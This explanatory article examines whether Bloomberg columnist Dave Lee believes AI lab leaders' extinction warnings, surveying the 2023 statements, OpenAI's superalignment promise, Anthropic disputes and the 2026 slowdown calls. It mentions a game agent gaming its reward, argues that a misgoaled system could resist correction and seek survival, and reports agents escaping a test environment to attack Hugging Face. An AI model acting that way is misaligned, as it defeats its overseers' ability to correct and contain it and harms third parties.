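# Dave Lee on warnings of AI catastrophe

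## Who is Dave Lee, and what are the warnings about?

Dave Lee is a technology columnist for Bloomberg Opinion in New York City. He writes about technology companies as businesses. Some of the most closely watched are now artificial intelligence (AI) labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models. Their chief executives have warned publicly that AI could lead to human extinction. Commentators disagree over whether these warnings are sincere, marketing, or a distraction from harm that AI is already doing. Lee's own position is hard to determine because Bloomberg keeps his columns behind a paywall, and much of the evidence is the few sentences he posted from each one.

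According to his personal site, Lee was the BBC's Silicon Valley correspondent from 2015 to 2019, moved to the Financial Times to cover Amazon and other large companies, and has been Bloomberg's US technology columnist since early 2023. Chris Roush (2023) reported the hire that February in *FT’s Lee joining Bloomberg Opinion*. He wrote that Lee spent more than a decade at the BBC in all, and that his earlier work included breaking news and sport there and jobs in London at the Evening Standard and the journalism trade title Press Gazette.

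Lee's column has mostly covered companies and their products, bosses and share prices. The Japan Times, which republishes some of his work, ran pieces on Meta's Threads app in 2023, a lawsuit over advertising in Amazon's Prime Video in 2024, and Nvidia's stock and Google's advertising business in 2025. Bloomberg Government's list for the winter of 2025–26 includes titles about memory chip prices and executives leaving Apple, and one opposing a White House "power grab" on AI. In September 2026 Lee posted columns on a $2,000 iPhone and on Muse, Meta's AI agent, along with two prompted by AI companies' calls to deliberately slow the most advanced AI development. He is not sceptical of AI in general. He lets his own Muse assistant, which he named Harold, buy things on Amazon, and he called Muse "plainly the most impressive product Meta has released in years".

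### What the warnings claim

In this debate, existential risk means the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends humanity's control over its future. Mass layoffs or a flood of fake videos would not count, however bad, because people could recover from them.

*Are AI existential risks real* (2025), from the think tank Brookings, lays out the usual argument. In this argument, engineers build a system that matches people across most mental work, then set it to improving AI systems, including itself. Each improved version is better at making the next, and ability climbs well past the human level. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965. The loop is dangerous because it is hard to give a machine the right goal. Developers already have this problem on a small scale. In one case, they trained a program to collect points in a racing game, expecting it to learn to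 win, but it learned to drive in circles picking up points without finishing the race.

That mistake is funny in a game. But a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has plenty of resources and nobody can switch it off, so a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal could end up working against the people trying to correct it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, considers a machine that pursues its own survival the most dangerous case.

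"Doomer" is an informal and often dismissive word for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause such a catastrophe. People used it for pessimists about oil supplies and overpopulation before applying it to AI. The word covers both campaigners who want AI development stopped and executives who are paying for it, a distinction that matters when discussing the labs.

### The two statements of 2023

Two public statements brought these fears to a general audience a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The earlier one is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Its signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and binding on all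 the key players, with governments imposing one if the labs would not. During those months, the labs and outside experts were to write shared safety rules, with independent auditors to check them. The signatories' worries ranged from propaganda and the automation of jobs to "loss of control of our civilization".

Jeremy Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune on 29 March that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. The Future of Life Institute has since counted 31,810 signatures. Bengio, three DeepMind researchers and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, also signed. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head the three leading labs, do not appear on the institute's list of prominent signatories.

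All three did sign the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released on 30 May. The one-sentence statement says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sara Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 people had signed. They included Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, and senior figures at OpenAI such as Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati. None of Meta's leaders had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) noted that LeCun, who led the company's AI research, had not signed either.

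Signing the March text meant endorsing a halt to a lab's own main line of work, whereas the May text committed nobody to anything, so the three chief executives' signatures on it are weaker evidence of conviction than they look. The center deliberately kept the May text short so that people who disagreed about remedies could still agree in public that the danger was serious. Even that agreement could be weak. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2023), who signed it, wrote two days later in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he expected new security risks to appear well before any hostile superhuman machine did, and that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements".

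### Taking the leaders at their word

On the sincere reading, lab leaders believe their warnings. The obvious difficulty is that they keep building the technology they warn about. Insiders say that if a careful lab stops, a careless competitor will build it first. In *Dear AI Companies*, a hostile post from June 2026, Cal Newport finds this reasoning in a report Anthropic published that month on AI systems improving themselves. In his parody, Ford announces that its pickup trucks may burst into flames and pleads that it can do nothing while "less cautious" carmakers exist.

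The reasoning is stronger than the parody makes it seem. Ford can end the danger from its trucks by recalling them, but a lab that shuts down removes only its own contribution to a danger that other labs would still create. People everywhere would suffer the consequences, whichever company caused them. This is also why the March letter's signatories asked for a pause that covered everyone. A leader who thinks this way could, without contradiction, keep building, warn the public and ask governments to hold all the labs back at once.

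Still, the defence depends on the lab being more careful than its rivals and on its presence not speeding up the race. Outsiders can't easily check either condition. Every lab can claim to be more careful than the others, and each additional well-funded competitor gives the rest a reason to hurry.

Timing offers some evidence that the warnings are sincere. In 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, Altman told a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Capital Brief, which recalls the remark, allows that it may have been a joke. Hinton's case is stronger, since he gave up a job at Google to speak freely about the risks, as Scott Galloway (2026) recounts in *Oppenheimer, Inc*. His conviction shows that a well-informed person can believe the warnings, but it doesn't show whether a chief executive with a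 company to finance does.

### The warning as advertisement

The marketing reading is the view that labs' warnings serve to make their products look powerful or to attract investment. Parmy Olson argued for it in 2023 in *We should worry more about AI’s creators than AI itself*. Like Lee, Olson is a Bloomberg Opinion columnist who covers technology, so her views are easy to mistake for his or for Bloomberg Opinion's own position. She argues that a vague threat of world-ending power lets customers imagine a machine that can do anything. They may reason that a technology that might one day wipe out humanity could do a lot for their business this year. She also points out that Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, talked openly about existential risk when they first asked investors such as Peter Thiel for money, and that they got it.

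That story shows that the warnings didn't frighten investors away, but it's harder to say whether they helped. The story fits the view that the warnings were sincere about as well, because the founders voiced the fear years before they had anything to sell to the public. Olson criticizes executives who speak of catastrophe in general terms, not the computer scientists who have long worked on making AI systems follow human values. She asks the executives why they would build the technology at all if they believed there was even a tiny chance of it ending civilization.

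Newport turned that question into a dilemma, first in an opinion piece for The New York Times and then in the June post. If the labs believe that their products might lead to widespread harm, he argues, the only moral course is to stop at once and put all their resources into stopping everyone else. If they don't believe it, they are frightening millions of people for the benefit of a few shareholders, which he considers just as monstrous. He calls the practice "doom trolling" and wants the labs to behave like ordinary consumer companies, explaining what their products are good for and what they cost.

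This argument has moral force, but it assumes that a lab can do more good by stopping than by staying in the race, which the labs dispute. It also doesn't show what lab leaders believe, because Newport condemns them whether or not they believe their own warnings. In another post, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport leans toward thinking they do, and describes Anthropic employees who seem willing to risk a "digital holocaust" for their vision of the future. A reader replying to the June post raised the case of the fossil fuel companies, which knew in the 1970s that their business carried grave risks and worked hard to hide them. A firm can believe its business is dangerous and carry on because it is profitable, though the AI labs are unusual in advertising the danger.

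### What the warnings crowd out

The distraction reading is the view that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI is doing now. Natasha Lennard (2026) argued a version of it in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept on 14 September, days after Altman, Amodei and Musk had backed a slowdown. Lennard says the executives may be sincere or may be after investment, but argues that either way, existential risk is "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Lennard points to the military use of AI, and notes that the warnings came just as opposition to data centers and support for banning AI in classrooms were growing across party lines.

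The argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so evidence that Altman or Amodei is sincere doesn't refute it. It does need proof that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other, and timing alone is weak evidence of that. By Lennard's own account, the public campaigns against data centers and classroom AI were gaining strength in 2026, after more than three years of extinction warnings from the labs.

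Olson's 2023 column has more specific evidence. She noted that the European Union was about to vote on a law that would force OpenAI to disclose the copyrighted material it used to build ChatGPT, and that talk of extinction drew attention away from it. She also described how Google fired Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell over their work on the biases of large language models, and how Microsoft and Twitter later broke up their AI ethics teams. These cases show that technology companies dislike scrutiny of present harms, but not that they used talk of extinction to escape it. The Google firings came about two years before either statement, and the Future of Life Institute cited Gebru and Mitchell's paper in the first footnote of its letter, which it probably wouldn't have done if it wanted to bury the paper.

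A milder position argues only about priorities, not about motives or distraction. In July 2025, Brookings argued that existential risk deserves research, but that more urgent harms should get most of the limited money and attention. That ranking relied on a judgement that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research. The judgement no longer holds, because by late 2026 AI was writing most of the leading labs' code and doing a growing share of their research.

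Lee may have started out close to this position. On 30 July 2023, The Japan Times ran his column "Secretive chatbot developers are making a big mistake" with the summary that Silicon Valley must be made to disclose more about how it builds its tools "before we can ponder existential threats". The newspaper may have written that summary itself, so it is at most a hint of Lee's view. Olson had made a similar argument a few weeks earlier, that people cannot hope to control a dangerous system later if its makers won't let anyone examine it now.

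### Holding more than one reading at once

A commentator can treat the executives' warnings as both a sales tactic and an earnest prediction, as Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* does in equal measure. The belief that AI will be powerful enough to end the world also appeals to investors because of that power, so a founder can mean the warning, notice that it helps to raise money, and repeat it more often as a result. The repetition may displace front-page coverage of a dull but useful disclosure law without anyone having planned it.

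The warnings aren't guaranteed to help sales, either. Lennard concedes that AI stocks fell in the days after the September 2026 warnings. Galloway, writing that same week, admitted that he didn't know what was going on. He was certain only that a few companies were taking the gains from AI and leaving the public with the risks. Someone can hold that view and still think the executives are honest, so a business columnist who points out that a warning helps a lab's finances isn't necessarily accusing its chief executive of lying.

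## Does Lee think lab leaders mean what they say?

In April 2026, Lee wrote that Sam Altman was "highly unpredictable and prone to falsehoods". OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO) that might value it at more than $1 trillion. *Altman Is His Own Risk Factor in OpenAI’s Mega-IPO* responded to an investigation of Altman that The New Yorker had published on 6 April. Advisor Perspectives (2026), a site for financial advisers, had reposted Lee's whole column by 9 April.

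A company going public has to tell investors about its "risk factors". Lee argues that OpenAI's documents will probably leave out one of the biggest, its chief executive, Sam Altman. His case is mostly commercial. He thinks Altman can't turn anything down, so OpenAI has spread itself across a video app, a web browser, a gadget and much else while Google and Anthropic gain on it. Lee writes that if Altman can't set priorities, he should consider whether he is the right person for the job. Lee lists seven consequences of this lack of focus, none of them about safety. They range from ChatGPT's falling market share to Walmart building a better shopping chatbot than OpenAI's own engineers did.

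Lee devotes one paragraph to safety, mixing his own judgements with other people's. In his own view, Altman's hard-charging approach is a poor fit for such a disruptive technology. He attributes to Altman's critics the complaint that Altman's competitive impulses pushed safety aside. He then writes, without attribution, that OpenAI's promises to support superalignment generously "turned out to be hollow". Superalignment was OpenAI's name for its work on getting AI systems far more capable than people to act as people intend. The "hollow" remark may still be part of the critics' complaint, but Lee doesn't distance himself from it. OpenAI released a white paper on the same day as the investigation, and the timing looked to Lee like an attempt to counter fears about safety. He expected the paper to come nowhere near settling them.

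### The superalignment promise

In *OpenAI #16*, the AI blogger Zvi quotes at length from the investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. By their account, in the spring of 2023 Altman stopped talking about endowing a prize and argued instead for a superalignment team inside OpenAI. In its announcement, the company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, potentially worth more than a billion dollars. It justified the expense by citing the danger of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. The company warned that if nobody solved the problem of controlling AGI, it could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction".

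Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that it actually got 1 to 2% of the company's computing power. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic. Sutskever left in May 2024, and Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024) described him as OpenAI's last influential leader known to question Altman's push to deploy AI fast. OpenAI dissolved the team that year, before it had finished its mission.

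The two percentages measure slightly different things. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by the date of the announcement, whereas the four insiders estimated a share of everything the company had, which was presumably growing. On those figures, OpenAI could have kept its promise only if its computing power grew ten- to twentyfold before it closed the team the following year. That is hard to believe, and Murati reportedly made an excuse for missing the target rather than claiming OpenAI had met it. The insiders had lost an internal fight and may have remembered it unkindly, but "hollow" still seems a fair word.

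The rest of the investigation is mostly about whether people can trust Altman. Before the board fired him in November 2023, Sutskever had assembled seventy pages of Slack messages as evidence against him. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before founding Anthropic, had kept notes in which he blamed the company's problems on "Sam himself". The reporters found no single conclusive piece of evidence in either set of documents, but they found many smaller alleged deceptions, such as offering two people the same job and misleading people about safety requirements. Altman often answered that he didn't remember, and Lee calls him "conveniently forgetful".

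Lee admits that all this falls short of a scandal. He objects that OpenAI never published a full internal investigation of the firing, so the matter remains a problem for the company. Sutskever had concluded, more specifically, that Altman's behaviour was not conducive to creating a safe AGI. Lee treats the episode as a reason for shareholders to be nervous and doesn't mention what Sutskever thought was at stake.

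Zvi summed up the white paper as a proposal for a sort of "new deal" and rejected it in two words. Lee's prediction was safe, because a new proposal was always unlikely to satisfy people who were angry about an old promise.

### Doubting Altman and doubting the danger

Lee's complaint about superalignment gives investors reason to doubt Altman's word, but it leaves open whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Similarly, if a landlord promises sprinklers and never installs them, tenants learn that they can't rely on him, but they have no reason to conclude that the building won't burn.

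Leike and Sutskever, who first made the complaint, wanted the computing power because they took the danger seriously, and the broken promise is much more alarming if they were right. Lee uses their complaint for a different purpose. He describes superalignment mildly, as making sure AI acts in a way that suits humanity's aims, and leaves out the risk of extinction, which OpenAI had named in its announcement.

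One remark in the column does cast doubt on the danger itself. Noting that OpenAI needs a seemingly endless amount of money to pursue AGI, Lee asks in passing, "is AGI even possible?" If it isn't, the usual argument for existential risk fails. But Lee presents this as a question a careful investor should ask before paying for the attempt, and in the next paragraph he takes it for granted that AI will be highly disruptive. The remark shows little more than that he wasn't committed to the labs' forecasts in April 2026.

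The column also doesn't support the view that lab leaders' warnings are marketing, though Lee had evidence he could have used for it. In 2015, according to Zvi's excerpts, Altman wrote that a superhuman machine might wipe people out without malice, while pursuing some other goal. OpenAI's early programmers took large pay cuts to work for a non-profit that promised to put safety before speed. Leike called the superalignment team "a pretty effective retention tool". Then in June 2025, Altman, who now had a huge business to run, published a cheerful essay, "The Gentle Singularity", that compared the unsolved problem of controlling AI to the algorithms that keep people scrolling on Instagram.

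Zvi concludes that Altman played the risks up when that was useful and down when it wasn't, though he also thinks Altman stayed candid for longer than was good for the business. On this account, the warnings were a pitch to employees more than to customers. This is a stronger version than Olson's of the view that the warnings were marketing, because it explains why Altman's tone changed. Lee doesn't use this argument, though it would have suited his column about a man whose statements shift to suit the moment.

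Lee comes closest to answering this when he recalls that Altman once threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union over proposed regulation, then quickly backed down. "You can tell a lot about a person by their reflexes," Lee writes. A leader who feared his own technology could still dislike a particular law, though he might be expected to welcome rules in general. Lee takes the episode as evidence of Altman's temperament and doesn't say what it implies about his beliefs.

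### Anthropic and the cost of a principle

Lee had been kinder to Anthropic. In October 2025 its co-founder and head of policy, Jack Clark, published the essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". According to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), Clark argued that too many people were pretending AI couldn't threaten humanity, and that they had to face the threat before anyone could tame it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI "czar", replied that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending the rules to a company's advantage, and Sacks was accusing Anthropic of scaring state legislators into passing laws that hurt startups. His accusation resembles the view that the warnings are marketing, except that they are aimed at politicians instead of customers.

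Lee spoke to Clark and wrote about the dispute on 15 October. The headline, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025), presents the company's principles as the reason for the attack, whereas Sacks saw a scheme. Editors often write headlines, so the wording alone doesn't prove that Lee thought the principles were genuine. Sacks evidently saw the column as a challenge, though. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) mentions that he responded to a Bloomberg column about the administration targeting the company, which was very probably Lee's.

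The best evidence in the dispute concerns a California law, SB 53, which requires AI developers to be more open about their work and protects whistleblowers. The Decoder, in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, cites Bloomberg's observation that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. OpenAI said it could "live with" the law, but only after the bill had passed. Clark told Bloomberg that Anthropic would have preferred a national standard but that Congress moves slowly. He compared the law to the labels on food and medicine.

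Supporting a rule that binds your own company is some sign of sincerity, but it isn't decisive, because a company seeking regulatory capture would also support rules that hurt its competitors more than itself. Clark answered that he favoured simple rules with thresholds that protect startups. That counts against Sacks's version of the theory, since a company trying to suppress startups would be unlikely to ask for their exemption. His position doesn't rule out a wish to inconvenience larger rivals.

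Lee supported state regulation a month later, in *A White House Power Grab on AI Would Be a Huge Mistake* (2025). The White House wanted to revive a ban on state AI laws that the Senate had rejected by 99 votes to 1, and was ready to impose it by executive order if Congress refused again. Lee objected that this would leave a few powerful people in the technology industry to decide how AI develops and who benefits. His argument is about who holds power over AI, and it doesn't depend on AI posing a risk of extinction.

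In February 2026, Lee proposed something like a test of sincerity. His *Anthropic Should Stand Its Ground Against the Pentagon* (2026) opens with the saying that values aren't truly values until they cost you something. Amodei was about to meet the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, in a dispute over the military's use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic wanted to keep limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation the government created to defend against foreign spies, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*.

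This test is useful because outsiders can apply it without knowing what lab leaders privately believe. OpenAI fails it badly, since it promised its superalignment team a large share of its computing power and didn't provide it. Lee doesn't make that comparison, but his low opinion of Altman and his encouragement of Amodei are consistent with it.

The test has limits as evidence about catastrophe. Surveillance and weapons are things a customer might do with existing AI, so a lab could refuse them and still exaggerate the risk of extinction. A chief executive who gives up money for one principle is only a little more believable on others. Amodei had also shown that he could soften his position. A week after Sacks's attack, Axios reported, he issued a conciliatory statement that quoted Vice President JD Vance's view that AI would probably both help and hurt people. Amodei said this "perfectly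 captures our view", a much milder tone than that of Clark's essay, where Clark called himself "deeply afraid".

### Was Mythos too dangerous to release?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic said it would give its new model, Mythos, only to a small group of organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic did so because Mythos might power cyberattacks unless software makers could first test it against their own products. According to Zvi, the model had already found thousands of previously unknown security flaws.

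Lee returned to the decision a month later, on 7 May, in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (2026). He wrote that some sceptics wondered whether Anthropic was holding Mythos back because it lacked the computers to serve everyone who would want it. Anthropic said its only motive was safety. Lee reported that the accusation had grown louder because outside analysis suggested Mythos might be less of an advance than Anthropic had implied, and because people across the industry were talking about how unreliable the company's services had become.

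On his blog, Lee quotes Wade Foster, who runs the automation company Zapier, about the shortage. Foster praises Anthropic's models but says the company bought far less computing power than OpenAI and is feeling the effects. Anthropic's Claude Design tool had failed just as he was finishing a presentation.

This is the closest Lee came to the marketing reading before September 2026. It is an unusual version of that reading, because the sceptics suspected Anthropic of using a safety warning to make a shortage look like a responsible decision. Lee reports their suspicion and explains why it spread, but he doesn't adopt it. The headline presents the shortage as real, but not as the motive for the restriction.

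That caution was sensible. Foster's evidence shows that Anthropic was short of computers, which is compatible with Mythos being dangerous. A company in both positions would have given up unusually little by making the safe choice, so by the standard Lee had set in February, the restriction is weak evidence about Anthropic's values either way. Later events didn't settle the matter. Three weeks after his column, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that the company credited "swift progress" on safeguards for its plan to offer models with similar hacking abilities to all customers. A sceptic could reply that it had found more computers in the meantime. The argument was only about hacking, so someone who thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos could still accept its warnings about extinction.

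### The harms Lee writes about most

Lee's columns often describe harm that AI is already doing. *The Many Problems Keeping Sam Altman Awake at Night* (September 2025) opens with Altman telling the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he hadn't slept well since ChatGPT launched. He was worried about very small decisions at OpenAI that can affect millions of people. His remarks came amid a series of reports of mentally unwell people turning to ChatGPT for help, sometimes with tragic results. Lee judged that Altman was "only half-joking", which at least allows that the worry was real, and added that it surely wasn't the only thing on his mind.

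*Don't Throw Out the Keyboard in the AI Revolution* is about a less dramatic harm. Lee had emailed Harshith Vaddiparthy, a technology executive, to ask how reliable Anthropic's coding tool was. The Mythos column covered a similar subject, so Lee probably wrote this one around the same time, in spring 2026. Vaddiparthy dictated his thoughts, had software turn them into a document, checked it and sent it to Lee. He insisted that the point of view was his own.

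Lee thinks he was kidding himself. He argues that people work out what they think by writing it down, so a thought only spoken aloud is half a thought, like "a raw egg cracked into a cold pan". If Lee is right, people can lose something by delegating their writing even when the software makes no mistakes and they approve every word. This harm doesn't depend on AI becoming more capable.

Lee is more cheerful in his columns on Meta's Muse. On 23 September 2026 he complained that Amazon was making it hard for his agent to shop there. He saw established companies protecting their advantages, and warned that consumers would lose out if their agents couldn't work with all the services they use. He wrote that the companies would have to cooperate or risk being forced to open up. The next day he compared Muse to the iPod, as a stylish version of existing technology that ordinary people would actually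 want.

About a week after writing about the labs' calls for a slowdown, Lee argued that AI agents should have more access to people's accounts and to shops. The two positions are consistent, because an assistant that buys things with its owner's permission is very different from a machine that nobody can switch off. But his argument suggests that fear of losing control of AI doesn't shape how he judges the products he tries.

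Lee's interest in present harms doesn't by itself show that he sees warnings of catastrophe as a distraction. He would also have to claim that one concern crowds out the other, as Lennard did outright. In the parts he has made public of his columns on Altman's sleep, on writing and on Muse, Lee doesn't weigh these effects against catastrophic risk. The only hint that he ever ranked them is the 2023 summary in The Japan Times, which put disclosure first and may not be his own wording.

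## How did Lee respond when AI companies asked for a slowdown?

Lee published two columns about a slowdown on 15 September 2026. By then, a resignation at Anthropic had grown within a week into a dispute involving the American and Chinese governments.

People were already uneasy about AI agents. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models had broken out of their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Lee covered Hugging Face as a business story on 3 September. Nvidia was buying the company for about $13 billion, and his headline called the deal a "bargain hedge".

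### From a resignation to a presidential post

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September and gave his reasons on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before 2030, and said, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he said that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit their fear in private. If so, they have been understating the danger in public rather than exaggerating it for marketing.

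Coxon had little to gain from a stunt. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at the company, backed him up. TheWrap reported that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought the risk from present models was low but worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making such a system act as people intend.

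Coxon gave the familiar explanation that people at Anthropic keep building because they don't trust anyone else to act responsibly. He wrote that many at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed what was at stake.

The post had more than 150 million views by 10 September, when Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that it was vague. Coxon offered no emails or specific incidents, and he named no project that anyone could shut down. That is a fair criticism of the post as a guide to action. The post is better as evidence about belief, because a senior colleague publicly agreed with it under his own name, though it doesn't show that the belief is correct.

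Lee's column on 9 September was about the new iPhone, and he posted nothing about Coxon on his site that week. He took up the subject once chief executives and heads of government were arguing about it.

Altman told Fortune on Friday 11 September that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were due to meet in Washington on 24 September, could win the Nobel Peace Prize if they struck a deal on AI safety. The next day, Amodei (2026) published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He added that "progress will still seem fast", so he wasn't asking anyone to stop. He wanted the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit", and outside auditors to work inside the labs. Altman agreed, and said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year.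 Elon Musk also supported a slowdown.

Trump rejected the idea three days in a row. *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) quotes his post of 14 September, in which he wrote that the country already had such a president "in spades". He mocked Amodei for pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as fear-mongering the same day.

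### Lee on a pact with China

Lee opens *A US-China Pact on AI Is Possible, But Not by Posturing* by writing that any hope of the summit doing something "to mitigate the harms of artificial intelligence" seems to have been dashed. He blames a president "unwilling to acknowledge the pivotal moment that faces us" now that AI companies themselves want to slow down.

The word "pivotal" is Lee's own judgement, which he doesn't attribute to Amodei or anyone else. He also faults Trump for failing to respond to the call, which would be odd if he thought the companies were putting on a show. The sentence is therefore good evidence that Lee took this call seriously. It is weaker evidence of what he thinks about the companies' motives, since a request by several rivals for limits on their own work could be a turning point even if each had selfish reasons for making it.

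According to the headline, a pact is possible but posturing is preventing one. Lee's opening paragraph, the part he posted publicly, doesn't give terms for a pact or explain why China would accept one. Other people's accounts from the same week give some idea of whether he was realistic.

*Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports the views of advisers who follow both governments. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA said that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue" on the safety of the most advanced models, but that the two countries hadn't agreed on basics such as which models to test and how. George Chen of The Asia Group thought they might discuss a promise not to turn AI into a weapon, and principles for keeping it out of the hands of criminals and terrorists who could attack banks or power grids. Neither government wants such attacks, so this is the easiest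 kind of agreement to imagine. Amodei's minimum, that neither country should use AI to develop biological weapons, was similarly modest.

A speed limit would be much more demanding, because each government would have to trust that the other's labs were holding back. Amodei also made it harder to persuade Beijing by repeating, in the same essay, his view that the United States shouldn't sell advanced chips to China, and by comparing the competition to the nuclear arms race on television. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that he was asking China to slow down while America kept its lead. Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong (spelled "Brosi" in Fortune) called the essay "self-serving editorializing" that arrived just as Chinese models were catching up.

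So Lee had some grounds for thinking a pact was possible, if only a narrow one. His opening is less fair, because it blames only Trump. Xi had his own reasons to refuse a slowdown, and Chen said that China didn't need American permission to speed up or slow down. Still, Trump had closed off the discussion in a way that Xi had not. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the meeting, but Trump left himself little to negotiate by announcing that he was the only safeguard needed.

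That claim would probably have annoyed Lee whatever he thought about extinction. Ten months earlier he had objected to the White House's attempt to block state AI laws, arguing that it would leave decisions about AI to a few powerful people.

The summit went roughly as Lee expected. Yang (2026) reported in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that it ended on 25 September with a two-month extension of the countries' trade truce. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a risk that both countries shared, but thought competition still hindered cooperation.

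### Would a slowdown hurt chipmakers?

Lee's other column that day, *Chipmaker Stocks Will Weather Any AI Slowdown*, was for investors. AI stocks had fallen after the warnings, and the column addresses the fear that companies like Nvidia would suffer if AI development "takes a breather". Lee asks whether AI companies would still need all the data centers they are building, and replies, "The answer is yes. And then some."

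He posted that answer without the reasons or figures behind it. The most obvious reason is that labs use chips both to train new models and to run existing ones whenever customers ask a question or set an agent to work. A slowdown in training wouldn't reduce the computing power needed to serve customers. Lee knew how much of that need was unmet, because in May he had written about Anthropic's shortage of computers and its unreliable service. A company in that position could fill new data centers for some time without training anything more powerful.

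Whether this holds depends on the kind of slowdown, which Lee leaves open with the phrase "whatever that looks like". Under Amodei's version, labs would keep training better models at a gentler pace, so chipmakers would have little to fear. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a few days before Coxon's post was much stricter. According to TheWrap, it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced models until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Chipmakers would lose a good deal of training business under that law, though people could keep using existing models. If governments limited the number of chips or data centers directly, chipmakers could hardly avoid being hurt. The "any" in Lee's headline is too strong for that case, and his word "breather" suggests he meant something milder and temporary.

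Olson also pointed out that many businesses would rather use small, cheap models than the most powerful ones, and that OpenAI had cut the price of its small Luna model by 80% in July. A small model needs less computing power for each task, so chip demand would keep growing only if customers responded to lower prices by giving AI much more to do. They may well do that, but a slowdown wouldn't guarantee it.

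On the day Lee's columns appeared, Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both spoke at a conference in San Francisco. Amodei repeated his call for a slowdown, while Huang's advice was to "run as fast as you can", according to the Guardian, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). If Lee is right about demand, Huang had less reason to object than he seemed to think.

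Lee's reassurance to shareholders in the chip column doesn't necessarily mean that he didn't believe in the danger, because people who worry about human extinction often give the same sort of advice. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, wrote that the investment tips he had received from them were mostly optimistic, starting with "buy Nvidia". He explains that they expect AI to become enormously powerful and think this carries a real chance of killing everyone. The first belief matters more to the stock market. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will end, so even a convinced doomer might hold chip stocks.

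The column therefore gives very little evidence of Lee's view of existential risk, but it shows that he could treat a slowdown as a practical possibility and work out who would lose money.

### How much does "pivotal" commit him to?

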